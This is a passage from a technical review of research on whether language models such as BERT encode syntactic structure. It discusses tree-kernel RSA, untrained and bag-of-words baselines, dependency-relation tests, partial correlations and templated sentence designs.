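3. **Describe the same sentence by its tree.** Compute the tree-kernel similarity between s and each anchor, which gives another 200 numbers, y(s).
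4. **Fit a linear regression from one list to the other.** It has the form

   y(s) ≈ W · x(s) + b

   where W is a table of 200 × 200 weights and b is a list of 200 constants.
5. **Score the predictions.** Use the fitted regression on sentences it has not seen, and correlate the predicted tree similarities with the real ones.

With this method, the untrained arithmetic encoder scored 0.63, compared with −0.33 under plain RSA at the same λ. These scores are compatible because the regression can reweight the similarities, while plain RSA uses them as they are. If a network's similarities were an exact mirror image of the tree similarities, high wherever the others were low, plain RSA would give −1, but the regression would learn to reverse the sign and would score 1. The regression can also ignore anchors that don't help and magnify small differences that do.

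Plain RSA measures whether sentences with similar trees already have similar vectors, while the regression measures whether tree similarity can be predicted from the vectors after training on examples. The review *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) lists the study among methods without trained parameters, but that is true only of plain RSA. The regression has 40,000 trained weights, so it should be classed as a probe.

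Predictors trained on the activations of untrained networks often do well. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) trained small classifiers on the hidden states of several LSTMs. The tasks included predicting each word's part of speech and its supertag, a detailed label that describes how the word combines with its neighbours. Their data has 1,327 supertags, and a correct sequence of them nearly determines the parse.

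With about 50,000 labelled sentences, an untrained LSTM came within 3 percentage points of the best trained network on parts of speech and within 8 on supertags. With 1% of those sentences, it did worse than every trained network and worse than a rule that gives each word its most frequent tag regardless of context.

Zhang and Bowman suspected that the classifiers were extracting the neighbouring words and memorising which tags went with which combinations. They therefore trained classifiers to identify those neighbouring words, and this worked better with the untrained LSTM than with any trained network. An untrained recurrent network retains recent words fairly accurately, and a predictor trained on enough examples can infer some grammar from them. The 0.63 for arithmetic probably has a similar explanation, since the symbols of an expression determine its tree.

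### English sentences

For English there is no task that requires a network to preserve exactly the parse tree, so baselines have to do the work that known answers did for arithmetic. Chrupała and Alishahi took 2,002 sentences from a treebank and delexicalised their trees. They then compared several ways of representing the sentences:

- A bag-of-words baseline counts how often each word occurs and ignores the order.
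- InferSent is a recurrent encoder that learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another.
- BERT-large is a version of BERT with 24 layers.

They tested InferSent and BERT both with their trained weights and with random ones. At λ = 0.5, the correlations with the tree kernel included these:

| Representation | Correlation with tree kernel, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| Bag of words | 0.18 |
| InferSent, trained | 0.30 |
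| BERT-large, trained, best layer | 0.32 |
| BERT-large, trained, last layer | 0.16 |

These correlations are modest. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line fit to the other explains, which is 10% for BERT's best layer, 9% for InferSent and 3% for word counts. The 0.02 gap in correlation between BERT and InferSent does not show that BERT is better, because BERT's figure is the highest of many layers. Its best scores came from layers 15 to 22. The last layer matched the trees slightly less well than word counts did, so a researcher who tested only that layer might have concluded that BERT encoded almost no syntax.

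The untrained versions of both networks also had sizeable correlations with the trees at λ = 0.5. At λ = 1, the trained networks still correlated with the trees, but word counts and untrained networks did not. In the regression, by contrast, word counts and untrained networks scored moderately well at both values of λ.

Whether an untrained network appears to represent syntax depends on how much weight the kernel gives to large tree fragments and on whether the researcher fits any parameters. *Language Models as Models of Language* summarises the study as finding a significant correspondence between the networks' geometry and the parse trees. That summary is fair for the trained networks, but at λ = 0.5 it would also be fair for a list of word counts.

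### Why word counts correlate with trees that contain no words

Word counts correlate with delexicalised trees, even though the trees contain no words, because words are unevenly distributed across constructions. "The" almost always begins a noun phrase, "of" usually introduces a prepositional phrase, and "because" usually introduces a clause. Two sentences that share such words are likely to share pieces of structure too.

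The table illustrates the effect with three short sentences, giving the similarity of each to "The dog chased the cat". Word similarity is the cosine between the two sentences' lists of word counts.

| Compared sentence | Word similarity | Tree similarity, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The girl praised the boy | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| Dogs chase cats | 0 | 0.38 |

The word counts put the sentences in the right order only because of "the". The sentences' nouns and verbs are misleading here, since "Dogs chase cats" is about the same animals.

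The kernel itself also contributes. The smallest fragment in a delexicalised tree is a part of speech with the placeholder X below it. If sentence a has a_t words with part of speech t, and sentence b has b_t of them, these fragments add

   λ · Σ a_t · b_t

to the raw kernel, where the sum runs over all the parts of speech. This is a comparison of part-of-speech counts, and word order and phrases play no role in it. Word counts can predict it reasonably well because the common function words each tend to have one part of speech.

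How much this matters depends on λ. For example, "The dog chased the cat" and another sentence with the same tree each have two determiners, two nouns and a verb, so there are 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 matches between single words. With λ = 0.5, these matches account for 4.5 of the raw kernel's 13.35, or about a third. With λ = 1, they account for 9 out of 90, or a tenth. The rest comes from fragments that span several words, most of which are harder to predict from a word list. This fits the English results, in which the correlation for word counts disappeared at λ = 1.

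However, setting λ = 1 also puts nearly all pairs of sentences close to the maximum distance, so the baselines may have lost their correlation partly because there was less variation left to predict. The loss is therefore not clear evidence that λ = 1 removes the influence of words.

Word counts also can't distinguish sentences that arrange the same words differently. "The man with the dog saw the cat" and "The man saw the cat with the dog" have a bag-of-words distance of 0, although their trees differ. A network that beats the bag-of-words baseline might do so because it represents such differences, but it could also do so for less interesting reasons.

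### What an untrained baseline controls for

The untrained networks' correlations probably also depend heavily on shared words. Before training, each word's vector is random but stays the same every time the word occurs, so sentences with words in common give the network partly the same input. The resulting sentence representations are roughly bags of words, with some sensitivity to order because of how the network combines its inputs.

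Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi (2020), in *Analyzing analytical methods*, examined how much an untrained network's apparent knowledge depends on the method of analysis. They tested three speech networks for knowledge of phonemes, the distinctive sounds of a language. A transformer and a recurrent network were trained to transcribe speech, and a second recurrent network was trained to match spoken captions with pictures. The study compared trained and random weights for each network, using both probes and RSA.

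The results were clearest when the researchers averaged the activations over a whole utterance. Both methods then gave much higher scores for trained than for untrained networks. With single moments of speech, RSA gave low scores everywhere, while the probe found phonemes in the untrained recurrent networks nearly as well as in one of the trained ones. If the researchers had used only that probe, they would have concluded that training made little difference.

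Most of the scores for untrained networks were well above zero, and Chrupała and colleagues recommend also running every such analysis on random weights. The baseline should also have the same architecture as the trained network. In every layer, an untrained recurrent network mixes each moment with the one before, so higher layers hold more context. This makes phonemes easier for a probe to detect. In an untrained transformer, each position already combines all the others in the first layer, and the probe's scores don't improve with depth. A random BERT would therefore be a poor baseline for InferSent, and vice versa.

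Comparing a trained network with a random one doesn't rule out the possibility that almost any sensible grouping of items might correlate a little with the trained network, even if the grouping has nothing to do with grammar. Papadimitriou and Prince guard against this by randomising the hypothesis instead of the network. One of their syntactic matrices groups verbs into classes that take the same arguments. They compare it with a control that has the same number of classes of the same sizes, filled with randomly chosen words. For parse trees, a similar control would give each sentence the tree of another sentence of the same length. This would keep any correlation that comes from length but break the link with each sentence's own structure.

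### How much the networks add to word counts

BERT's best layer scored 0.32 and word counts scored 0.18. The difference of 0.14 does not say how much BERT adds, since the two may predict the same part of the tree similarities or different parts. Chrupała and colleagues faced this problem with captions. Two captions may sound alike because they describe similar pictures, and a network that matches captions with pictures might have similar vectors for them on that account. They measured the network's own contribution with the coefficient of partial determination:

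   R² = (e₁ − e₂) / e₁

Here e₁ is the squared error when a regression predicts the similarities of the captions' sounds from the similarities of the pictures alone, and e₂ is the squared error once the network's similarities are added. The coefficient is the share of e₁ that adding the network's similarities removes. With one added predictor, it equals the square of the partial correlation. The top layers of their speech network still contributed substantially after controlling for the pictures' similarities.

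For the English sentences, the published correlations are enough to work out a lower limit, provided that they cover the same pairs. Word counts alone leave 1 − 0.18² = 96.8% of the variation in tree similarity unexplained. BERT's best layer alone leaves 1 − 0.32² = 89.8%. A regression that uses both can't fit worse than one that uses BERT alone, so it leaves at most 89.8%. Adding BERT to word counts must therefore remove at least

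   (0.968 − 0.898) / 0.968 = 7.2%

of the remaining variation, which corresponds to a partial correlation of at least 0.27. For InferSent, the same reasoning gives 6.0% and 0.24. There is no such minimum for BERT's last layer, because it scored lower than word counts.

Sampling error is unlikely to explain this. The roughly two million pairs of the 2,002 sentences are not independent. In part of their speech study, Chrupała and colleagues avoided this problem by using each item in only one pair. Doing that here would leave 1,001 pairs and a margin of error of roughly 0.06 on each correlation. The gap between BERT's best layer and word counts is more than twice that, and the gap between BERT and InferSent is far smaller.

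So the trained networks' distances contain information about parse trees that word counts miss, but that information need not be about hierarchical structure. A bag of words treats "dog" and "girl" as no more alike than "dog" and "because", whereas a trained network has learned that "dog" and "girl" occur in similar places. A network that recorded only how many nouns, verbs and determiners a sentence had would predict the single-word part of the kernel better than word counts can, and could outperform them without representing any phrases.

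Chrupała and Alishahi's baselines don't rule this out. A baseline that counted parts of speech would have been a harder test than one that counted words. The results at λ = 1 are some evidence that the trained networks encode more than part-of-speech counts, since large fragments matter more there and the networks still correlated with the trees.

### Tree kernels and newer models

The published tree-kernel scores all appear to date from 2019 to 2023. The latest are from *Wave to Syntax* (2023), which applied the regression on anchors to speech models. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison between sentence vectors and parse trees on a language model from 2025 or 2026. BERT-large's score of 0.32 is a poor guide to how current models would score, because BERT-large has only about 340 million parameters, roughly 1/2,000 as many as DeepSeek-V3.

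Tree kernels are still in use. *Similarity All The Way Up* (2026) applies a kernel like Collins and Duffy's to language models, but it compares family trees of languages, with branches such as Romance and Germanic, rather than parse trees. Linguists drew up one tree, and the other comes from clustering a model's representations of the languages.

Research on sentence syntax has mostly turned to structural probes, which are trained on path lengths in dependency trees. One recent result also matters for kernels. In *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, Chen and Chin (2026) used a probe to measure the distance between the subject and verb of an embedded clause in 13 models. The distance in the dependency tree was the same in all their conditions. But in every model, at a majority of layers, the probed distance was shorter than in a baseline condition for finite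 clauses ("that she left") and longer for infinitival ones ("her to leave"). Chen and Chin argue that another theory of grammar predicts this difference.

A syntactic matrix can't contain distinctions that its trees leave out. If a model encodes a grammatical distinction that the treebank's annotators did not mark, that distinction will lower the model's correlation with the matrix. A low score against one set of trees may therefore be due to the choice of grammar as well as to the model.

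## Do word vectors follow dependency relations?

A tree kernel compares whole parse trees, so its score can't show which grammatical relations a network represents. Lepori and McCoy tested single relations instead. They tested whether BERT's vector for a word, such as a verb, reflects the word's grammatical partner more than another word in the same sentence. They compared several hypotheses about structure with one network, the 12-layer version of BERT, whereas Chrupała and Alishahi had compared several networks with one hypothesis.

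### Rival hypotheses about the same vectors

The first experiment concerns the vectors of "is" and "are" in sentences like these:

- The doctors by the cars are ugly.
- The doctors by the trees are ugly.
- The lawyers by the cars are ugly.

Because of attention, BERT gives "are" a different vector in each sentence. If the vector mainly reflects the subject of "are", it should be similar in the two sentences about doctors, which have the same subject. If it mainly reflects the non-argument noun, a noun that is neither the subject nor the object of the main verb, it should be similar in the two sentences that mention cars, which have the same non-argument noun.

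To turn these possibilities into dissimilarity matrices, Lepori and McCoy used GloVe, which gives every word one fixed vector of 300 numbers regardless of the sentence it is in. GloVe derives these vectors from the company that words keep in a large collection of text. For each sentence, they joined the GloVe vector of the verb end to end with the GloVe vector of one noun:

| Hypothesis | What stands for "The doctors by the cars are ugly" |
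|---|---|
| Subject | "are" joined to "doctors" |
| Non-argument | "are" joined to "cars" |
| Null | "are" joined to a random noun that is not in the sentence |

For both BERT and each hypothesis, the distance between two sentences is 1 minus Spearman's coefficient between their vectors. Spearman's coefficient also measures how well each hypothesis's distance matrix matches BERT's.

Every hypothesis includes the verb so that none is favoured by the difference between BERT's vectors for "is" and "are", which is probably large whatever the nouns are. GloVe also makes the distances graded, so "doctors" can be closer to "lawyers" than to "cars". A matrix of zeros and ones would put every pair of different nouns at the same distance.

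Even the null hypothesis scores well, because half of each of its vectors describes the right verb. The scores are therefore weak evidence about syntax, and Lepori and McCoy interpret only the differences between them. They calculated these differences on 100 random samples of 200 sentences and applied a sign test, which depends only on the number of samples in which each hypothesis scores higher.

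### Verbs and their subjects

Lepori and McCoy generated their sentences from two templates. One puts a prepositional phrase after the subject, as in the examples above, and produced 1,863 sentences. The other uses a relative clause, as in "The doctor that sees the lawyer is tall", and produced 1,869. Any noun could fill either position, so the collection includes "The cars by the doctors are ugly". The two nouns in each sentence were either both singular or both plural, so the form of the verb did not show which was its subject.

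| Sentences | Subject | Non-argument noun | Random noun | Subject minus non-argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With prepositional phrase | 0.524 | 0.478 | 0.440 | 0.046 |
| With relative clause | 0.667 | 0.651 | 0.600 | 0.016 |

Both nouns in the sentence fit BERT's verb vectors better than a random noun does, and the subject fits best. Closeness in the string can't explain the subject's advantage, because the non-argument noun is always nearer to the verb.

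But the subject is also always the first noun. If BERT's vectors carried more information about the first noun of any sentence, whatever its grammatical role, the scores would come out in the same order. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need sentences where the subject comes second, such as "Near the cars, the doctors are waiting". In those sentences the subject is also the noun nearer the verb, so the test would need both word orders.

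Lepori and McCoy matched the subject and the non-argument noun to the verb in number, but they do not mention doing the same for the random noun. If they did not, those two nouns may have fitted better than the random noun partly because plural nouns go with "are". This would not affect the comparison between the subject and the non-argument noun.

### Pronouns and their antecedents

The second experiment avoids the problem of position. It concerns pronouns and their antecedents, the nouns they refer to:

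- The person believes that the politician loves himself.
- The person believes that the politician loves him.

"Himself" is a reflexive pronoun and must refer to a noun in its own clause, here "politician". "Him", which Lepori and McCoy call a pronominal, can't refer to a noun in its own clause, so it refers either to "person" or to someone not mentioned in the sentence. Lepori and McCoy generated 1,828 sentences with reflexives and 1,826 with pronominals, and joined the GloVe vector of the pronoun to that of one noun.

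| Pronoun | Antecedent | Other noun | Random noun | Antecedent minus other noun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive | 0.717 | 0.696 | 0.663 | 0.021 |
| Pronominal | 0.726 | 0.715 | 0.691 | 0.011 |

The antecedent scores higher in both rows. This wouldn't happen if BERT's pronoun vectors were always closer to the first noun or always closer to the nearest one, because "person" comes first in both rows and "politician" is nearer the pronoun in both. The result is therefore better evidence for a grammatical relation than the result for verbs. The antecedent's lead is larger for reflexives, where it is also the nearer noun, so nearness may still have a small effect. However, Lepori and McCoy advise against comparing scores across sentence types.

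BERT might still be using a more complicated positional rule that links "himself" to the nearest noun and "him" to the first one, without representing clauses. In this template, that rule gives the same answers as the grammar. It would fail on "The politician near the lawyer loves himself", where the nearest noun is "lawyer" but "himself" refers to the politician.

### The main verb in sentence vectors

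In their third experiment, Lepori and McCoy tested whether the main verb, the head of the dependency tree, also has the most influence on BERT's sentence vector. They used the hidden state of the marker at the start of the input as the sentence vector. This time each hypothesis consisted of a single word's GloVe vector, so nothing raised all the scores together. The null hypothesis used a verb that did not occur in the sentence.

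| Example | Sentences | Verb | Subject | Object | Subject's adjective | Object's adjective | Random verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The painter swims. | 200 | 0.221 | 0.104 | – | – | – | −0.034 |
| The happy politician talks. | 1,273 | 0.218 | 0.113 | – | 0.148 | – | 0.010 |
| The person moves a lamp. | 1,572 | 0.301 | 0.113 | 0.185 | – | – | 0.017 |
| A scary lawyer likes the red chair. | 1,995 | 0.313 | 0.094 | 0.132 | 0.083 | 0.055 | 0.014 |

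The verb scored highest with every template, by a much wider margin than in the other experiments. Below the verb, the order followed the dependency tree less closely. In sentences like "The happy politician talks", the adjective scored higher than the noun it depends on. The object also scored higher than the subject, which Lepori and McCoy could not explain.

The choice of words may explain this result. In the experiments on verbs and pronouns, the same nouns could fill both positions, so if GloVe represented some of them poorly, this would affect both hypotheses about equally. In the third experiment, each position had its own list of ten words. Ten words have only 45 pairwise distances, and a score depends heavily on how well those distances in GloVe match the corresponding differences in BERT. The verbs could have scored highest because they differed more in meaning than the nouns, or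 because GloVe represented them better. In the examples, the subjects are people and the objects are household items, so the lists may also explain why objects scored higher than subjects.

In *Representation biases in sentence transformers*, Nikolaev and Padó (2023) generated 672 sentences of the form "The cat quickly chases the dog", using the same nouns as subjects and objects. They then used a regression to estimate how much each shared word raised the similarity between two sentence vectors. For a 24-layer BERT, with the vectors of all tokens averaged, sharing the verb raised similarity only slightly more (0.78 standard deviations) than sharing only the subject (0.75) or only the object (0.69). In a second set of sentences, without objects, a shared subject raised similarity more than a shared verb (1.27 against 0.58). The gap was smaller (0.65 against 0.49) when they repeated the test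 with different words.

Nikolaev and Padó also tested two sentence transformers, which are networks trained further to give similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings. For the sentences with objects, a shared subject counted about twice as much as a shared verb in one network and over three times as much in the other.

These results limit the claim about main verbs to one way of making a sentence vector, and the word lists leave some doubt even there. But these results don't refute Lepori and McCoy's, because every word contributes directly to an averaged sentence vector, while the marker is not a word of the sentence. Nikolaev and Padó left the marker out of their comparison because its vectors gave poor results.

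### How reliable the small differences are

In the experiments on verbs and pronouns, the leads range from 0.011 to 0.046. Lepori and McCoy report p < 0.001 for each, but the sign test gives this result whenever about two thirds or more of the 100 samples favour the same hypothesis. The test assumes that the samples are independent, and they are not, because they are all drawn from the same pool of sentences. Each sample contains 200 of 1,863 sentences, so each sentence is in about 11 of the 100 samples. For sentences like "The painter swims", each sample contains 50 of only 200, so each sentence is in about 25.

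Drawing more samples would make p smaller without adding any new sentences. The test therefore shows that a lead is stable within one collection of sentences, but not that it would recur with other nouns or another template. For verbs and pronouns, the result has the same direction in two kinds of sentence, which is more persuasive than the p-values.

A stricter test would shuffle labels, as significance tests for RSA commonly do, by randomly exchanging "subject" and "non-argument" within sentences. Cowley, Lau and colleagues use a test of this kind in *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026). They cite Lepori and McCoy for the general method and apply it to analogies in newer models. In the language model gemma-2-2b-it, the arrangement of water words, such as "icy water" and "boiling water", had a correlation of 0.62 with the arrangement of temperatures in degrees Celsius.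 After they shuffled the labels, the correlation still averaged 0.31 because many of the distances involved the same words, so zero would have been the wrong baseline, as with Lepori and McCoy's random nouns.

Lepori and McCoy examined only BERT's last layer, reasoning that vectors there depend most on context. Grammatical relations may be clearer in other layers. In Chrupała and Alishahi's experiments with the larger BERT, the last layer matched parse trees only half as well as the best layer. The small leads could therefore understate what other layers represent. Lepori and McCoy also report no results for an untrained BERT, which would have shown whether the architecture alone gives some positions more influence than others.

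### Trained classifiers on the same question

Lepori and McCoy also tried to answer their question about verbs and pronouns with trained classifiers, without success. For verbs, the classifier received BERT's vector for the verb joined to the GloVe vector of one other word in the sentence, and predicted whether that word was the subject. In the sentences with prepositional phrases, five of the six candidate words are not the subject, so always answering "no" is right 83% of the time. The classifier was also right 83% of the time, and it found only 0.3% of the subjects. The classifiers for non-argument nouns and for antecedents also did no better than always answering "no".

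This failure reveals almost nothing about BERT, because the classifier could not have succeeded. It was a logistic regression, which gives each candidate a score of the form

   score = u · g + v · b + c

where g is the candidate's GloVe vector, b is BERT's vector for the verb, and u, v and c are trained weights. Within one sentence, b is the same for every candidate, so v · b raises or lowers all their scores equally. Which candidate scores highest depends only on u · g, and therefore only on the candidate word itself. If "doctors" scores higher than "cars" in "The doctors by the cars are ugly", it also does so in "The cars by the doctors are ugly", where it is not the subject. To match a noun with a verb vector, a classifier needs terms that multiply the two together.

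Klafka and Ettinger (2020), in *Spying on your neighbors*, succeeded with a different set-up. They trained classifiers to predict a property of one word in a sentence from only the last-layer BERT vector of another word. They used 4,000 sentences such as "The lawyer questioned the judge" for training and 1,000 for testing. From the verb's vector, the classifiers recovered the subject's number and animacy with high accuracy, and its gender about 75% of the time, where chance was 50%. When they had to pick the subject from 30 nouns, their accuracy was far above chance but well below 100%. They could recover nothing about the subject from the verb's GloVe vector, so the information must have come from the context. The pattern also held when a clause such as "who was hungry" separated the subject from the verb.

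However, Klafka and Ettinger could recover the subject's identity about as well from BERT's vectors for other words, including "the", so finding the subject in the verb's vector isn't evidence of a special link between subject and verb. Lepori and McCoy cite this result as a reason to prefer RSA, since they wanted to know how strongly a vector reflects each word, not only whether it does. But a researcher could also address that question with classifiers, by training one to name the subject from the verb's vector and another to name the non-argument noun from the same vector, then comparing their accuracy.

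RSA can also miss information that a classifier detects. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) reports that in GPT-2 and Llama 3.1, trained probes could tell synonyms from antonyms, but the cosine similarities between word vectors were nearly the same for both. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the probes used words in a prompt and the similarities used words without one.

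### Evidence from later models

Nobody seems to have repeated Lepori and McCoy's three experiments on a newer model, although their code and sentences are public. Papadimitriou and Prince cite them for building dissimilarity matrices from a model's activations, but they study vectors that don't depend on context and so can't show links within a sentence.

Newer work on attention heads, the separate units that carry out attention within a layer, also holds the words constant while varying their arrangement. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) uses lists of paired items and presents each list twice, with the pairs in opposite orders. The last word is the same both times, but belongs to the first pair in one version and the second pair in the other. A head that tracks words should produce similar outputs when the word is the same, while one that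 tracks positions should do so when the pair has the same place in the list. One group of heads clearly followed position, and another showed traces of both. The lists have no grammar, but the design separates two explanations that make the same prediction in Lepori and McCoy's experiment on verbs.

Other studies suggest that verb vectors reflect which nouns are present more than their roles. *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles* (2024) compares verbs that suit the roles of the preceding nouns with verbs that don't. The models' verb representations were only weakly sensitive to those roles and more sensitive to the nouns' meanings. This is consistent with Lepori and McCoy's results for relative clauses, where the subject scored 0.067 higher than the random noun but only 0.016 higher than the non-argument noun.

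The subject of a sentence is also not always the one who acts. In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared "The lawyer saved the author" with its passive, "The author was saved by the lawyer", and with "The author saved the lawyer", which reverses the roles. In BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon, the reversed sentence was closer to the original than the passive was. BERT's verb vectors gave a similar result. This doesn't conflict with Lepori and McCoy's finding, because "author" is the grammatical subject of both comparison sentences. A verb vector that reflected its subject would differ from the original in both, and so would not show who saved whom.

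Denning and colleagues found clearer evidence in BERT's attention. A classifier using the attention weights of one head in layer 11 could tell whether two sentences had the same or reversed roles 79% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In most of the constructions tested, verbs in that head attended more to the agent (the one acting) than to the other participant.

Later evidence on pronouns is less favourable, though it concerns prediction. *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions* (2023) measures how much each earlier word contributes when a model predicts the next one. For personal pronouns, the most important earlier word matched the antecedent with a precision of 27%, against 37% for a rule that picks the most recent pronoun. These scores describe the model before it has read the pronoun, while Lepori and McCoy studied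 the pronoun's own vector, which BERT computes from the whole sentence. A model could make little use of the antecedent when predicting "him" and still link the two after reading "him".

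## How do templated sentences separate syntax from shared words?

Delexicalising removes words from the parse trees but not from the model's sentence vectors. In ordinary text, shared words can raise a correlation with syntax, as they probably did for Chrupała and Alishahi's bag of words. They can also lower it if shared nouns and verbs account for so much of the distance between two vectors that the effect of structure is hard to see, as with the four sentences about the dog, the cat, the girl and the boy.

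Researchers can reduce both problems by writing their own sentences from templates, which are fixed grammatical frames whose slots take different words. This lets them control which words occur with which structure.

### Crossing structures with words

In a crossed design, every structure appears with every set of words:

| Words | Active | Passive | Cleft |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog, chase, cat | The dog chased the cat | The cat was chased by the dog | It was the dog that chased the cat |
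| girl, praise, boy | The girl praised the boy | The boy was praised by the girl | It was the girl that praised the boy |
| nurse, thank, driver | The nurse thanked the driver | The driver was thanked by the nurse | It was the nurse that thanked the driver |

All three columns contain the same nouns and verbs, so these can't explain differences between columns. The syntactic matrix puts two sentences from the same column at distance 0 and all other pairs at distance 1. A second matrix, for words, does the same with the rows.

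One might expect the two matrices to be uncorrelated, but they have a negative correlation that depends on the size of the design. With n structures and n word sets there are n² sentences, and each has n² − 1 possible partners. Of these, n − 1 have the same structure and n − 1 have the same words. None has both, because the only sentence with the same structure and the same words is the sentence itself. The proportion of pairs with the same structure is therefore

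   p = (n − 1) / (n² − 1) = 1 / (n + 1)

and the proportion with the same words is also p. For two columns of zeros and ones, the covariance is the proportion of pairs that match in both respects minus the product of the two proportions, which here is 0 − p². Each column has a variance of p(1 − p). The correlation is then

   r = −p² / [p(1 − p)] = −p / (1 − p) = −1/n

This gives −0.5 for two structures and two word sets, −0.25 for four of each and −0.1 for ten of each. With s structures and w word sets, the same reasoning gives −1/√(sw), so two structures with fifty word sets also give −0.1. The correlation arises because RSA leaves out each sentence's distance from itself. Including those distances, which are all zero, would make the correlation exactly 0.

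### Removing the effect of the words

Partial correlation deals with the rest of the overlap. Write r_ms for the correlation between the model's distances and the syntactic matrix, r_mw for the correlation between the model's distances and the word matrix, and r_sw for the correlation between the two hypotheses. The partial correlation between model and structure, controlling for words, is

   r_ms·w = (r_ms − r_mw · r_sw) / √[(1 − r_mw²)(1 − r_sw²)]

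The numerator subtracts the correlation expected between the model and structure only because both are related to words. The denominator rescales the result to the variation that words don't explain.

In the four-sentence example, the raw score was −0.189 for structure and 0.945 for words, and r_sw is −0.5. The numerator is −0.189 + 0.472 = 0.283. The denominator is √(0.107 × 0.75), which is also 0.283, so the partial correlation is 1.0. Spearman's coefficients give the same value. The layer appeared insensitive to syntax in the raw score, but it matches syntax perfectly once the formula removes the effect of the words.

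The partial correlation is 1.0 because every distance in the example equals 0.6 times its entry in the word matrix plus 0.2 times its entry in the syntactic matrix. It would still be 1.0 if the syntactic weight were 0.002, because it measures how consistently structure affects the distances after controlling for words. To find the size of the effect, a researcher has to look at the distances themselves. Here, changing the structure adds a third as much distance as changing the words. In a real network, distances also vary for many other reasons, so partial correlations are far below 1.

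A larger design makes the raw score less misleading. With ten structures and ten word sets, a layer that followed the same rule would have a raw correlation with structure of 0.23 instead of −0.19. The correlation could not exceed 0.32 in a design of any size, because words would still account for most of the variation.

A partial correlation can remove only the word differences that the word matrix contains. In that matrix, all different word sets are equally far apart, whereas a model may place "dog" nearer to "girl" than to "driver". In a crossed design, this leftover effect of the words is the same for every structure. In ordinary text, it may be related to structure, and the partial correlation would then count it as syntax.

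### What each change to a sentence isolates

Active and passive are only one possible contrast. Researchers have altered sentences in several other ways, and each keeps different properties constant:

| Change | "The dog chased the cat" becomes | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| New content words | The girl praised the boy | Tree and function words | Nouns, verb and event |
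| Passive | The cat was chased by the dog | Nouns, verb and event | Tree, noun order, length, "was" and "by" |
| Swapped roles | The cat chased the dog | Tree and all the words | Noun order and event |
| Paraphrase | The dog ran after the cat | Event | Some words and often the tree |
| Scrambling | Cat the chased dog the | All the words | Word order, with no tree or clear event left |
| Nonsense words | The blick dorped the wug | Tree, function words and endings such as "-ed" | Meaning of the content words |

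Swapping the roles doesn't change the delexicalised tree. A model could represent parse trees perfectly and still give "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog" the same vector. This contrast therefore tests whether a model represents who did what to whom, which depends on syntax but goes beyond the shape of the tree. Scrambling destroys both structure and meaning, so a large effect doesn't show which loss caused it.

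### Verbs crossed with constructions

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Neural reality of argument structure constructions*, crossed four verbs with four constructions. For "throw", the constructions look like this:

- Transitive: "Anita threw the hammer."
- Ditransitive: "Chris threw Linda the pencil."
- Caused motion: "Pat threw the keys onto the roof."
- Resultative: "Lyn threw the box apart."

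The sentences come from an experiment that Bencini and Goldberg published in 2000. They asked 17 people to sort 16 such sentences into four piles by overall meaning, and the piles were closer on average to a sort by construction than to a sort by verb. Li and colleagues generated 1,000 similar sets from templates and had a clustering program divide the sentence vectors into four groups. They then counted how many sentences would have to change groups for the sort to be purely by verb or purely by construction.

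The test covered five networks of the same family, trained on between 1 million and 30 billion tokens. The network with the least training data grouped the sentences more by verb than by construction. The other four grouped them more by construction, and this tendency grew with the amount of data. An earlier study found a similar trend among English learners. Chinese beginners sorted sentences mainly by verb, while advanced learners sorted them mainly by construction.

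The design crosses structure only with the verb, since names and objects change from one sentence to the next. Two sentences with the same verb may have no other content words in common, so the result doesn't show that structure outweighs vocabulary in general. The constructions also differ in length. In the examples above, the transitive sentence has four words and the caused-motion sentence has seven, including a preposition. A network that encoded only length and a few function words could partly sort the sentences by construction.

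### Swapped agents and patients

*Do Artificial Language Models Learn Syntax–Semantics Mappings?*, a 2021 conference abstract by Guo, Snefjella and Blank, reports one of the first tests that kept the words and changed their roles. It used 94 sets of sentences for BERT and 92 for GPT-2, each starting from a sentence such as "The teacher praised the thinker". In both models, "The thinker praised the teacher" was closer to the original than either the passive "The thinker was praised by the teacher" or "The educator lauded the theorist", which describes nearly the same event in other words.

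Denning and colleagues, who include the abstract's three authors, later found the same order in four models and compared it with human judgements. They asked 120 students to rate the similarity of pairs of sentences. Each student rated only one pair of each kind, mixed with unrelated pairs, to make the pattern harder to notice. The table also shows each sentence's bag-of-words similarity to "The lawyer saved the author", measured as the cosine between their word counts.

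| Compared sentence | Same roles as the original | Word-count similarity | Rank in all four models | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The author saved the lawyer | No | 1.00 | 1 | Lower |
| The author was saved by the lawyer | Yes | 0.88 | 2 | Higher |
| The attorney rescued the writer | Yes | 0.57 | 3 | Higher |
| The attorney was rescued by the writer | No | 0.50 | 4 | Lower |

The students rated the two sentences with the original roles about equally, and well above the other two. Denning and colleagues conclude that syntax influences the models' representations more than roles do. The claim about roles is well supported, but the evidence for syntax is weak, because word counts alone put the four sentences in the same order as the models. The swapped sentence has exactly the same words as the original, while the passive adds "was" and "by".

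A second experiment in the abstract avoids this difficulty by comparing two passives with the original sentence, "Anna invited the composer". "The composer was invited by Anna" describes the same event and "Anna was invited by the composer" describes the reverse, but both contain the same words and have nearly the same tree. Guo and colleagues found that the reversed passive was no further from the original than the other passive was. This might mean that the models' distances hardly reflect roles. But the reversed passive also keeps the original order of "Anna" and "composer". If both roles and noun order affected the distances, the two effects could have cancelled out.

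Denning and colleagues used many more structures in their second experiment. They wrote 24 sentences about each of 50 events, combining twelve structures with two assignments of roles, for example "The man gave the woman the milk" and "It was the woman who was given the milk by the man". With only actives and passives, a classifier could tell whether two sentences described the same event by checking whether the nouns are in opposite orders and only one sentence contains "by", but no such simple rule works for all twelve structures.

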